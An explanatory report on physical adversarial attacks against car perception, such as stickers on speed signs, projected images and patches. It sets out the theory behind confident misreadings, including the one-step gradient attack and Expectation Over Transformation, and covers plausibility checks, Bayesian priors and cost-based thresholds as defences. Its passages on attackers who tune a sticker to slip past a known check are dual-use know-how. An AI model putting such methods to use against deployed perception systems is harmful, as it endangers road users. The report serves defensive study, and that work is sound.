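# Physical attacks on machine perception and the plausibility checks meant to catch them

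## What physical perturbations and plausibility checks are

A physical perturbation is a change to a scene, or to the signal a sensor receives from it, that makes an automated system misread the world. A sticker on a road sign, a printed pattern, a projected image or a beam of light aimed at a camera can do this. Systems that act on sensor data are at risk, such as robots, drones, driver assistance in cars and face recognition at gates. A plausibility check, or "sanity check", tests whether a reading fits known limits, earlier readings, other sources or the context. If it doesn't, the system does not rely on that reading.

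In a hypothetical case, a car with a camera that reads traffic signs drives down a residential street where the limit is 30 km/h. Someone has put a sticker on the speed limit sign. The car's software reads the sign as 80 with high confidence, and the car speeds up.

### From the scene to the action

Six stages lie between the sign and the acceleration. The first is the scene, which is the street, including the plate, the sticker, the low sun and a parked van. The sensor, here a camera, turns light into digital images, say twenty a second. The model is a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from labelled pictures instead of following hand-written rules. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes the model's output for each object as a box around the object, a label and a confidence score. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that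 need not equal the chance that the label is right. A model can give a wrong label a score of 0.97 because of how such models sort images.

At 30 km/h the car moves about 40 centimetres between images, so a sign that becomes visible at 50 metres appears in roughly 120 of them. The tracking software then joins these detections into one object with a history. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a design, used in some systems, that also stores a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it. The decision stage then sets a target speed of 80, and the action stage opens the throttle.

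Other writers divide the chain differently. Khan and colleagues count three modules (perception, planning and control) and put tracking inside perception, while *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) lists sensing, perception, tracking, trajectory prediction and motion planning. However the chain is divided, each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early error carries through to acceleration and braking. This is why the attacker in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* needs no knowledge of tracking, prediction or planning.

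A physical perturbation changes either the scene or what the sensor captures of it. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, call the first the physical domain (a sticker on a stop sign) and the second the perception domain (light shone into the lens, or sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser). *AD²* (2026) uses the confusingly similar term "physics-based attacks" for interference with the sensor hardware. Man and colleagues exclude changes made to the digital image after capture because an attacker who can rewrite the camera's output could probably rewrite the car's decisions too, and intrusion detection is meant to stop that.

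A check can run after any stage from the sensor onward. A check right after the camera can catch a black or frozen image. One after the model can catch a speed limit that no country uses, and one after tracking can catch a label that keeps changing from frame to frame. A check just before the decision can compare the result with a map. Later checks have more information to compare against, but the car is closer to the sign by the time they run.

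### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, put it in symbols. Take a model M and a clean image C that it labels correctly, so that M(C) = y, the true label. An adversarial example A looks the same as C to a person, yet M(A) ≠ y. A common way to enforce "looks the same" is a limit ε on the change to any single pixel:

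max |A − C| ≤ ε

With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8.

That definition suits an attacker who can edit the image file. Someone in the street with a sticker cannot adjust each pixel of the camera's view, and the sticker has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. The usual solution is a patch, a perturbation that changes only a small area of the image but can set the pixels there to any value. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea its name. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes this kind of work as loosening the original definition, because the size of the change is no longer limited.

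A patch can work even if people can see it. Man and colleagues point out that nobody inspects a moving car's video frames. Passers-by do see the sign, but Brown and colleagues note that they may take the pattern for art. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), accordingly leaves visibility out of its definition, which requires only a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

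### Hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks

The sticker in the street case is used for a misclassification attack, in which the system detects a real object but labels it wrongly. Khan and colleagues would call the attack targeted if the attacker specifically wanted the system to read 80, and non-targeted if any wrong number would have done. In a hiding attack, the system would fail to detect the same sign, and the car would keep following its previous limit, perhaps 50. In an appearing attack, a poster on a fence or an image projected onto a house wall makes the system detect an 80 sign where there is none. Khan and colleagues also describe attacks that leave the label unchanged but shift the bounding box, so that the car puts an object in the wrong place.

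An appearing or misclassification attack produces a reading that a check can examine. But a hiding attack produces no reading, so a check can detect the missing sign only if something else, such as a map or an earlier detection, gives reason to expect one there.

### Attack, fault and ordinary error

The car could read 80 without any attacker. Mud on the lens might cover part of the digit, or the camera might be failing; these are accidental faults. The model might also misread a clean plate through a working camera, because every model is sometimes wrong. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues likewise places flaws such as plain inaccuracy outside adversarial machine learning, because they arise without an adversary.

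A plausibility check examines the reading, whatever caused it, so one check may catch all three. But success against one cause is weak evidence of success against another. Unlike mud, an attacker can choose the street, the hour and the number to find a combination that the check lets through. Fault-testing results are therefore of little use in predicting how a check will perform against a deliberate attack.

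### What an attacker may know

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture and settings. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study this case mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the trained parameters.

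Papers define "black-box" differently. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) defines black-box knowledge as access to the model's inputs and outputs, whereas the black-box attacker in *AD²* cannot query the target at all. Such an attacker has to use a transfer attack, preparing the perturbation on an available model and using it on another whose inner workings are unknown. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic assumption for the sign-recognition systems in cars on sale, because manufacturers do not publish them. Road tests are needed to determine how well transfer attacks work on real cars.

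An attacker's knowledge of the check is separate from their knowledge of the model. Man and colleagues distinguish attackers who are unaware of the defence from those who know about it, know its parameters and also aim to evade it. Papers call the second kind "adaptive attackers", though "informed attackers" is plainer. In the street case, an informed attacker who learns that the car rejects any speed limit more than 40 km/h above the mapped one would try for 60 km/h instead of 80.

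### Five kinds of plausibility check

The simplest check is a range limit. Speed limits come from a short list, say the multiples of ten up to 130, so a reading of 380 fails. Research on vehicles that broadcast their position and speed to each other uses the same test. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle that reports 700 km/h. Such checks take almost no computation. The range limit does not help in the street case, because 80 is a valid speed limit.

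A rate-of-change check compares a reading with the ones just before it. If the model reads a sign as 30 in forty successive images and as 80 in the next, the check flags the change, because a painted sign does not change in a twentieth of a second. An electronic sign can, and would set off a false alarm. The check catches perturbations that work only from certain distances or angles, but it misses a sticker that causes the same misreading in every image, because the readings stay steady.

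Checking agreement between sources means comparing separate measurements of the same thing. The car might have a second camera with a different model, which might read the sign as 30, or it might have lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Khan and colleagues describe a common way to combine camera and lidar: the system projects the lidar's box into the camera image and accepts a match if the boxes overlap by more than a set threshold. This would expose a sign projected onto a house wall, because the lidar would detect only the wall. It does little against the sticker, because the plate is really there and lidar does not read digits. The second camera could also miss the attack, since it sees the same sticker. If both models misread it, they agree on a wrong answer, which is called a common-cause error.

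A check against a physical model can use the size of the sign in the image. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so a sign 20 pixels wide at 30 metres must be 40 pixels wide at 15, and the wheel sensors measure the distance driven. A picture of a sign on the back of a lorry that keeps pace with the car fails this check because it stays the same size. The sticker also passes this check, as it did the previous one. In vehicle networks, the "simple speed check" in *VeReMi* (2018) similarly compares the speed a vehicle reports with the speed implied by its successive reported positions. A car that reports 80 km/h should advance about 22 metres in a second, so its messages are inconsistent if they place it only 8 metres further on. Process plants use the same reasoning. Inst Tools, a trade site, gives the example of a tank whose change in volume should equal the metered flow.

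The last kind of check compares the reading with its context or a map. The map lists 30 for this street, and the camera shows front doors, parked cars and a pedestrian crossing. Both provide evidence about the speed limit that does not come from the stickered sign. But maps go out of date. If the town raised the limit last week, the check will flag a correct reading, so how much a mismatch should count against the reading depends on probabilities.

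These kinds overlap, and the terms for them vary. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*, from 2016, uses "plausibility" for tests of one sender's data against a model of the world, and "consistency" for comparisons that typically involve several participants. According to the survey, comparing sources takes little knowledge of the domain, while a test against a model still works when most of the sources are dishonest. This report uses "plausibility check" more broadly, to include consistency checks, which compare two or more readings or model outputs with each other. Man and colleagues' PercepGuard is a consistency check in this sense, though it needs only a single camera. It compares an object's label with its movement, and raises an alarm if something labelled "person" moves like a car.

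### The verdict and the fallback response

A plausibility check either passes a reading or flags it. Engineers separately design the fallback response, which is what the car does after a reading is flagged. AUTOSAR, a partnership that writes software standards for cars, covers plausibility checks and substitute values (what the software uses in place of a rejected reading) in separate chapters of its guide to error handling. After flagging the 80, the car could keep the last limit it accepted, take the value from the map, ask the driver, or slow down and hand over control.

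The choice is easy for a doubtful speed limit, because staying at 30 loses a little time at worst. It is harder when the check flags a pedestrian detection as doubtful. Ignoring the detection could kill someone, but braking hard for every doubtful pedestrian risks a collision from behind. Verdicts of the same quality can therefore be useful or dangerous, depending on how the car responds to them.

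A flag does not prove an attack. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), which covers messages between vehicles and their surroundings, a single failed check is probably not enough to establish misbehaviour, and a pattern of failures over time is needed.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a check sorts readings. The detection rate is the share of false or attacked readings that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good readings that it flags. Many papers, Man and colleagues' among them, call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a fleet of cars collects 10,000 sign readings, 50 of them false:

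| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good readings | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false alarm rate is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Even so, most of the 244 flags fall on good readings, because those are much more common.

The two rates usually rise and fall together. A map check that flags speed-limit differences of 20 km/h or more will catch more false readings than one with a 50 km/h threshold, but it will also flag more genuine changes to the limit. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. It also applies only to the kind of attacks tested, so a rate measured against attackers who didn't know about the check does not apply to attackers who do.

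It also matters whether a false alarm rate is per sign or per image. A rate of 2% per sign sounds low, but at 2% per image, a good sign that appears in 120 images would have about a 91% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹²⁰) if the errors were independent. Neighbouring images look alike, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 2%.

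## Theory of why small changes cause confident errors

A model receives an image of a road sign as a list of thousands of numbers, which it combines into a score for each label. If an attacker shifts every number slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, the shifts add up to a large change in the score. A strong change to a small part of the image, such as a sticker, can have the same effect.

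### How small changes add up

Take the simplest kind of model, a linear one, and let it decide only whether a sign reads 80. The image has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score s. A positive score means "80", and the logistic function turns the score into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

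Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a clean 30 sign gets a score of −2.5. The model's confidence in "80" is then about 0.08, so it correctly rejects that reading. Now an attacker shifts every input by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds only 0.0005 to the score, but together they add

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The score rises from −2.5 to +2.5 and the confidence from 0.08 to 0.92. A shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, so a person would probably not notice it.

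A sticker cannot reach all 10,000 inputs. But if it covers 5% of them and changes each by 0.2, the result is the same:

| Change to the image | Inputs changed | Size of each change | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, in the harmful direction | 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Patch, in the harmful direction | 500 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Everywhere, in random directions | 10,000 | 0.01 | typically about 0.05, up or down |

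The last row represents camera noise. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs (√10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05). An attack of the same strength moves the score 100 times as far. A model that is robust to noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

The patch in the table could also be made stronger, since a brightness value can change by up to 1. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training object detectors to withstand physical attacks, uses both kinds of change. It limits changes across the whole image to 4/255, or about 0.016, and lets changes inside a patch use up to the full brightness range. Real networks also react more strongly to some parts of an image than to others, so the position of a patch matters. For training, PBCAT keeps only the half of each patch where changes affect the detector's error most.

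### Are neural networks linear enough for this?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general formula in which shifting each of n inputs by ε, with weights of average size m, moves the score by ε·m·n. The total shift therefore grows with n even when the limit per input, ε, is fixed.

Neural networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. A common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Over a short distance, such a network should respond much like a linear model. The gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to each input, then takes the place of the weights. This gives a one-step attack:

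η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image, J is the model's error on the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the inputs. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each input, and ε sets the size of the change.

On images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Training the network on random noise of the same size barely helped, and its error rate stayed between 86% and 90%. When the researchers gradually increased ε, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of values. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which may help explain why an imprecise physical copy can still work.

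A direct test contradicts the strict version of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from a normal image to its adversarial version and counted the linear regions it crossed. Under strict local linearity, both images should lie in the same region, but the path crossed many regions, significantly more than paths in random directions did. The adding-up argument can still hold without strict linearity, because crossing into a new region changes the slope of the score without necessarily reversing it, so many small shifts can still add up. Near-linearity therefore remains a useful approximation of how the score changes, though it is doubtful as a complete explanation.

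The linear view also suggests that transfer attacks work because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a group of twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The group misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% of those aimed at just one. Two cameras with similar models are therefore prone to errors from the same cause.

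### Patterns that people do not use

Near-linearity describes how a score moves, but doesn't explain why a model gives weight to patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns do help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses any pattern that improves it, including ones people don't notice.

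They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to an image x, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. In a hypothetical case, photographs of 80 signs share a faint texture from the way the factory prints the plates. The texture helps a model recognise the sign, but a slight change to the pixels can erase or imitate it.

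To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class. They then stored the image under the new label, so a person would see, say, a dog labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs. Guessing would give about 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%.

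The new model could not have learned this from the visible animals, because the labels no longer matched them. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In a harder version, a fixed rule chose the new class, so every visible dog had the same wrong label and the visible shapes were systematically misleading. The model still reached 43.7% accuracy.

The result has held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even initially sceptical research groups replicated and extended it. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% and 33.4% in the two versions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the relabelling test to five medical image datasets and found such features there too. Non-robust features can also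 cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which standard models do worse than models trained to resist attacks, and traces the errors to these features.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that these features explain every adversarial example, and Crawford and colleagues found a second kind. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' answers. Some alterations affected only the original model, and they call these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Bugs were common in weak attacks and almost disappeared in stronger ones. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks left the copies' answers almost unchanged, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8/255.

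The two kinds also differ in how well they withstand further changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples built to fool only one model kept it 4% of the time and returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

A camera in a moving car also sees a sign from changing angles and in changing light. If the result carries over, most attacks that work on the road will exploit shared features, which also makes them likely to fool a second model. This is an inference from experiments that used small digital images with changes spread over the whole picture, and none used stickers or road signs.

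### Overlapping concepts inside the network

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in the way networks store information. A network can represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, a widely used image model, distinguishes 1,000 classes with 512 internal numbers, so the directions that stand for the classes cannot all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for concept j as

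reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other concepts i

The term aⱼ is the strength of concept j itself. Each other concept i adds its strength aᵢ times the overlap between the two concepts' directions, vⱼ · vᵢ. Few concepts are active at once in a normal image, so the overlap causes little error, but an attacker can activate many in a combination that natural images never produce.

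Stevinson and colleagues calculated attack directions from the overlaps in small artificial networks, and the attacks that a search found closely matched them. The share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangements became more alike. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

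Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may even be the main cause. Their evidence is strongest in toy models, where changing the amount of superposition changed resistance to attack, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, they showed only that training against attacks changes superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a link to the features described by Ilyas and colleagues. On this account, training against attacks penalises features that an attacker can flip, so the network drops them and has fewer features to represent.

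Gorton and Lewis write that researchers have reached no consensus on the basic mechanism. The three explanations are compatible, since a network could respond almost linearly to non-robust features that it stores in overlapping directions. The explanation based on non-robust features has the best experimental support.

### Why a high confidence score is no warning sign

One might expect a fooled model at least to be unsure, so that the car could ignore any reading with a low confidence score. The way a model calculates the score makes this unlikely. With more than two labels, classifiers commonly use the softmax function, which generalises the logistic function. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the scores for the labels, the confidence in label k is

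pₖ = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … )

Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, and the exponential function turns moderate gaps into near-certainty. With two labels, a gap of 2.5 gives a confidence of 0.92, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The confidence of 0.97 in a wrong label, mentioned earlier, requires a gap of only about 3.5. An attacker can widen the gap with a small extra change to the input. In the linear example, shifting each input by 0.02 instead of 0.01 would take the score from −2.5 to +7.5 and the confidence in the wrong label to 0.9994.

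Nothing in this calculation measures whether the model has seen anything like the image before. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved how badly this can go wrong. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in the same region, so the gaps between the label scores grow in proportion to α. The confidence in the leading label k then approaches certainty:

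pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof requires that no two labels have identical weights in that region, which is a mild condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, so the evidence for cameras comes from their experiments.

An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on genuine test photographs, 0.825 on random noise, and 1.000, after rounding, on adversarial examples. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the genuine photographs also accepted practically all the adversarial examples, so it would have failed as a plausibility check.

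Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give low confidence on noise and on altered noise. At the same false alarm rate, the threshold now caught about 41% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but only 2.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Those attacks were designed only to produce a wrong label. An informed attacker would also try to pass the confidence check.

A check also cannot rely on adversarial examples always looking unlike the training data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rejects this difference as a full explanation of adversarial examples, citing work by Stutz and colleagues that found some among inputs that resemble normal data.

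### What distance, angle, light and printing change

The examples so far assume that the attacker's exact numbers reach the model. On the road, distance changes how many pixels the sticker fills, and the viewing angle distorts its shape. Sunlight and shade change its brightness, the printer gets some colours wrong, and the camera adds noise. So a pattern calculated for one view may line up with the wrong weights in another.

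Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the disturbances in the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for one pattern that works on average over many possible views. With x for the original pattern and x′ for the altered one, it chooses the x′ that maximises

E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

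- t is one transformation, such as a particular combination of distance, angle, light and printing error. The attacker draws it at random from a chosen range of conditions, T.
- t(x′) is the image that reaches the model after that transformation.
- P(y* | t(x′)) is the model's confidence in the wrong label y* that the attacker wants, here "80".
- The logarithm penalises views in which the attack fails badly. A confidence of 0.9 contributes −0.1 and a confidence of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so a few very good views cannot make up for many failures.
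- E is the average over the conditions in T. In practice a computer estimates it from a random sample of views at each step of the search.
- d(t(x′), t(x)) is the visible difference between the altered and the original pattern, which Athalye and colleagues measure as a colour difference after the transformation.
- λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping that difference small.

An attacker who doesn't mind a visible sticker can set λ to zero and limit the sticker's area instead. Brown and colleagues used the same averaging for their adversarial patch.

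A sticker that must work across many views generally has to change the input more than one designed for a single view. In the linear example, suppose each point on the sticker has a weight of 0.05 in the harmful direction in three quarters of the views, and in the opposite direction in the rest. Its average effect is then half as large (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5), so the sticker must change each input by 0.4 instead of 0.2 to move the average score by 5. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the pattern.

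An attacker can work from an approximate model of the street. Athalye and colleagues used rough approximations of lighting, camera noise and colour errors, and their 3D-printed turtle was still classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. But the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work. A sticker designed for distances of 20 to 50 metres might therefore lose its effect at 10 metres, and a rate-of-change check could then detect the change in the reading. However, the correct reading might not return at once. When the model did not classify the turtle as a rifle, it usually still failed to recognise a turtle, and often chose something related to a rifle, such as a revolver or a holster.

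## Theory of what prior knowledge says about a surprising reading

Because the confidence score is a poor indicator of errors, the car needs other knowledge, such as how rare 80 km/h limits are on residential streets. Bayes' rule combines this knowledge with the reading to give the probability that the reading is true.

### Bayes' rule in the street case

A prior is how probable a state of the world was before the reading came in. Write T for "the limit is truly 80" and R for "the model reads 80". Bayes' rule is then

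P(T | R) = P(T) · P(R | T) / [P(T) · P(R | T) + P(not T) · P(R | not T)]

P(T | R) is the probability that the limit is 80, given that the model reads 80. P(T) is the prior probability that the limit is 80. P(R | T) is the chance that the model reads a true 80 as 80. P(R | not T) is the misreading rate, the chance that it reads another sign as 80.

Assume that on streets like this one the limit is 80 in one pass out of 10,000 and 30 in all the others. The model reads a true 80 correctly 95% of the time and misreads a 30 as 80 once in 1,000. This gives

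0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.087

The reading of 80 therefore has about a 9% chance of being correct. In ten million passes, the cars encounter 1,000 signs that show 80 and read 950 of them correctly. They also encounter 9,999,000 signs that show 30 and, at an error rate of one in 1,000, misread 9,999 of them as 80. So only 950 of the 10,949 readings of 80 are correct.

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

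odds after the reading = odds before it × (rate of correct readings / misreading rate)

Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. The reading multiplies the odds of a true 80 limit by 950, but they started at 1 to 9,999. The misreading rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for the reading to be as likely true as false, and to about 1 in a million for it to be 99% likely to be true.

Now let the model read 60 instead, and suppose that 5% of such streets have that limit. With the same error rates,

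0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

In ten million passes there are now 475,000 true readings of 60 and 9,500 false ones. The model makes about as many mistakes as before, but far more of its readings of 60 are true. Each false 60 gets the same 98% probability of being correct as a true one, so a check based on this probability accepts it. Prior knowledge therefore protects the car mainly against errors that produce surprising readings.

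### Why the confidence score cannot replace the misreading rate

The calculation requires a misreading rate, and the model's confidence may not be a reliable source for it. A score of 0.97 does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong 3% of the time.

This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which gives this example, found that neural networks of that time were usually overconfident. Rescaling the scores with a single fitted number, called temperature scaling, greatly reduced the problem on most of the paper's datasets. But the method assumes that later images resemble the ones used for fitting. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that when the images changed, calibration error rose in every model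 tested, even after temperature scaling.

A perfectly calibrated score would still have a prior built into it, namely how often each label occurred in the data behind the calibration. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to exchange that prior for another. If p is the probability under the old base rate b, then the probability p′ under a new base rate b′ follows from

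p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose half the signs in the calibration data were 80s, so b = 0.5. A score of 0.97 can then be right for the test data, where it means odds of about 32 to 1 that a sign is an 80. On the residential street, where b′ is 1 in 10,000, the same score means odds of about 32 to 9,999, which is a probability of 0.3%.

Elkan's formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so 30 signs must still look as they did in the calibration data. A sticker breaks that assumption. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, measured how attacks affect the confidence of 14 models that classify small photographs. They compared pairs of images, one clean and one attacked, and counted how often the model was less confident about the attacked one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure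 was 37% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255. At 8/255 it was 2.3%, so the model was more confident about the attacked image in nearly all pairs.

A car could distrust very high confidence scores instead of low ones, but an attacker can stop raising the score once it reaches the level of a clean sign. Models also vary in how confident they are when an attack fools them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a baseline network averaged only about 64% confidence in its wrong answers under one strong attack.

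### The misreading rate at an attacked sign

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over many signs. If a sticker makes the model misread one particular sign on 90% of passes, the rate at that sign is 0.9, but the fleet's average barely changes. If attackers have altered one sign in 10,000 this way, the average rises only from 0.00100 to about 0.00109.

| Reading | Prior | Misreading rate at this sign | Probability that the reading is true |
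|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 60 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 80 | 0.01% | 9 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 60 | 5% | 9 in 10 | 5.3% |

At the attacked signs, the probabilities are almost the same as the priors, because the model reads the number nearly as often when it is false as when it is true. The car's calculation doesn't account for the attacks in the last two rows, so it still gives 98% for a false 60, when the correct figure is about 5%. The mistake matters less for a false 80, because 8.7% is already low enough for the car to treat the reading as doubtful.

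### Setting the threshold from the costs

The car also needs a rule for choosing an action based on a probability. Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if it fits the less probable state of the world. In his example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Let p be the probability that a reading is true. Let A be the harm from acting on a false reading, and B the harm from ignoring a true one, both measured against the right decision. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) · A, and ignoring the reading has one of p · B. Acting is better when

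(1 − p) · A < p · B, or p > A / (A + B)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The following values are assumptions.

| Reading | A: acting on a false reading | B: ignoring a true reading | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 sign on a residential street | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Tyre debris ahead of a lorry in dense traffic | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Pedestrian on a quiet street | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

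For the lorry, braking needlessly is worse than hitting the debris, because a car close behind might hit the lorry, whereas the debris would only damage a bumper. If needless braking has a harm of 20, hitting the debris has a harm of 1, and there is a 60% chance that the debris is real, then braking hard has an expected harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8 and driving on has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The lorry should therefore drive on, even though the debris is probably there.

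With a pedestrian, failing to brake is the more harmful error. Suppose the camera reports someone stepping into the road, and the probability that this is true is only 2%. If braking for nobody does 1 unit of harm and hitting a person does 1,000, the expected harm is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for braking and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for driving on. The car should brake, although there is probably nobody there. This low threshold also means that someone could stop the car with a fairly unconvincing picture of a person.

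Accident data give a rough idea of how much the harm of false braking varies. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed hundreds of reports of false braking in Freightliner and Western Star lorries. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, 24 of them involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA found the braking generally did not create a significant risk of rear-end collisions. These counts do not give accident rates, because they leave out the distances driven, but they suggest that a threshold suitable for a car may be wrong for a lorry.

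A plausible reading may also be worth rejecting if acting on it wrongly would do enough harm. If driving at 60 in a 30 zone is 100 times as harmful as driving at 30 in a 60 zone, the threshold for accepting a reading of 60 is 100/101, or about 99%. The reading has a 98% probability of being true, so the car should reject it, even though this means rejecting all 475,000 true readings along with the 9,500 false ones.

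### Holding a reading

A car does not have to decide at once. It can hold the reading, which means that it keeps its present speed and looks for more evidence, such as the next sign. If holding costs h, whatever the truth turns out to be, there are three zones:

- act if p > 1 − h/A
- reject if p < h/B
- hold if p lies in between

For the sign on the residential street, suppose holding has a loss of 0.05. The car should then reject a reading if the probability that it is correct is below 5%, act on it if the probability is above 99.995%, and hold it otherwise. The reading of 80 has a probability of 8.7%, so the car should hold it, stay at 30 and check the next sign.

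*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970, in the simpler form where both kinds of error cost 1. With a holding cost of 0.2, a system acts on a reading if its probability is above 0.8, rejects it below 0.2, and holds in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the system does not need to distinguish them.

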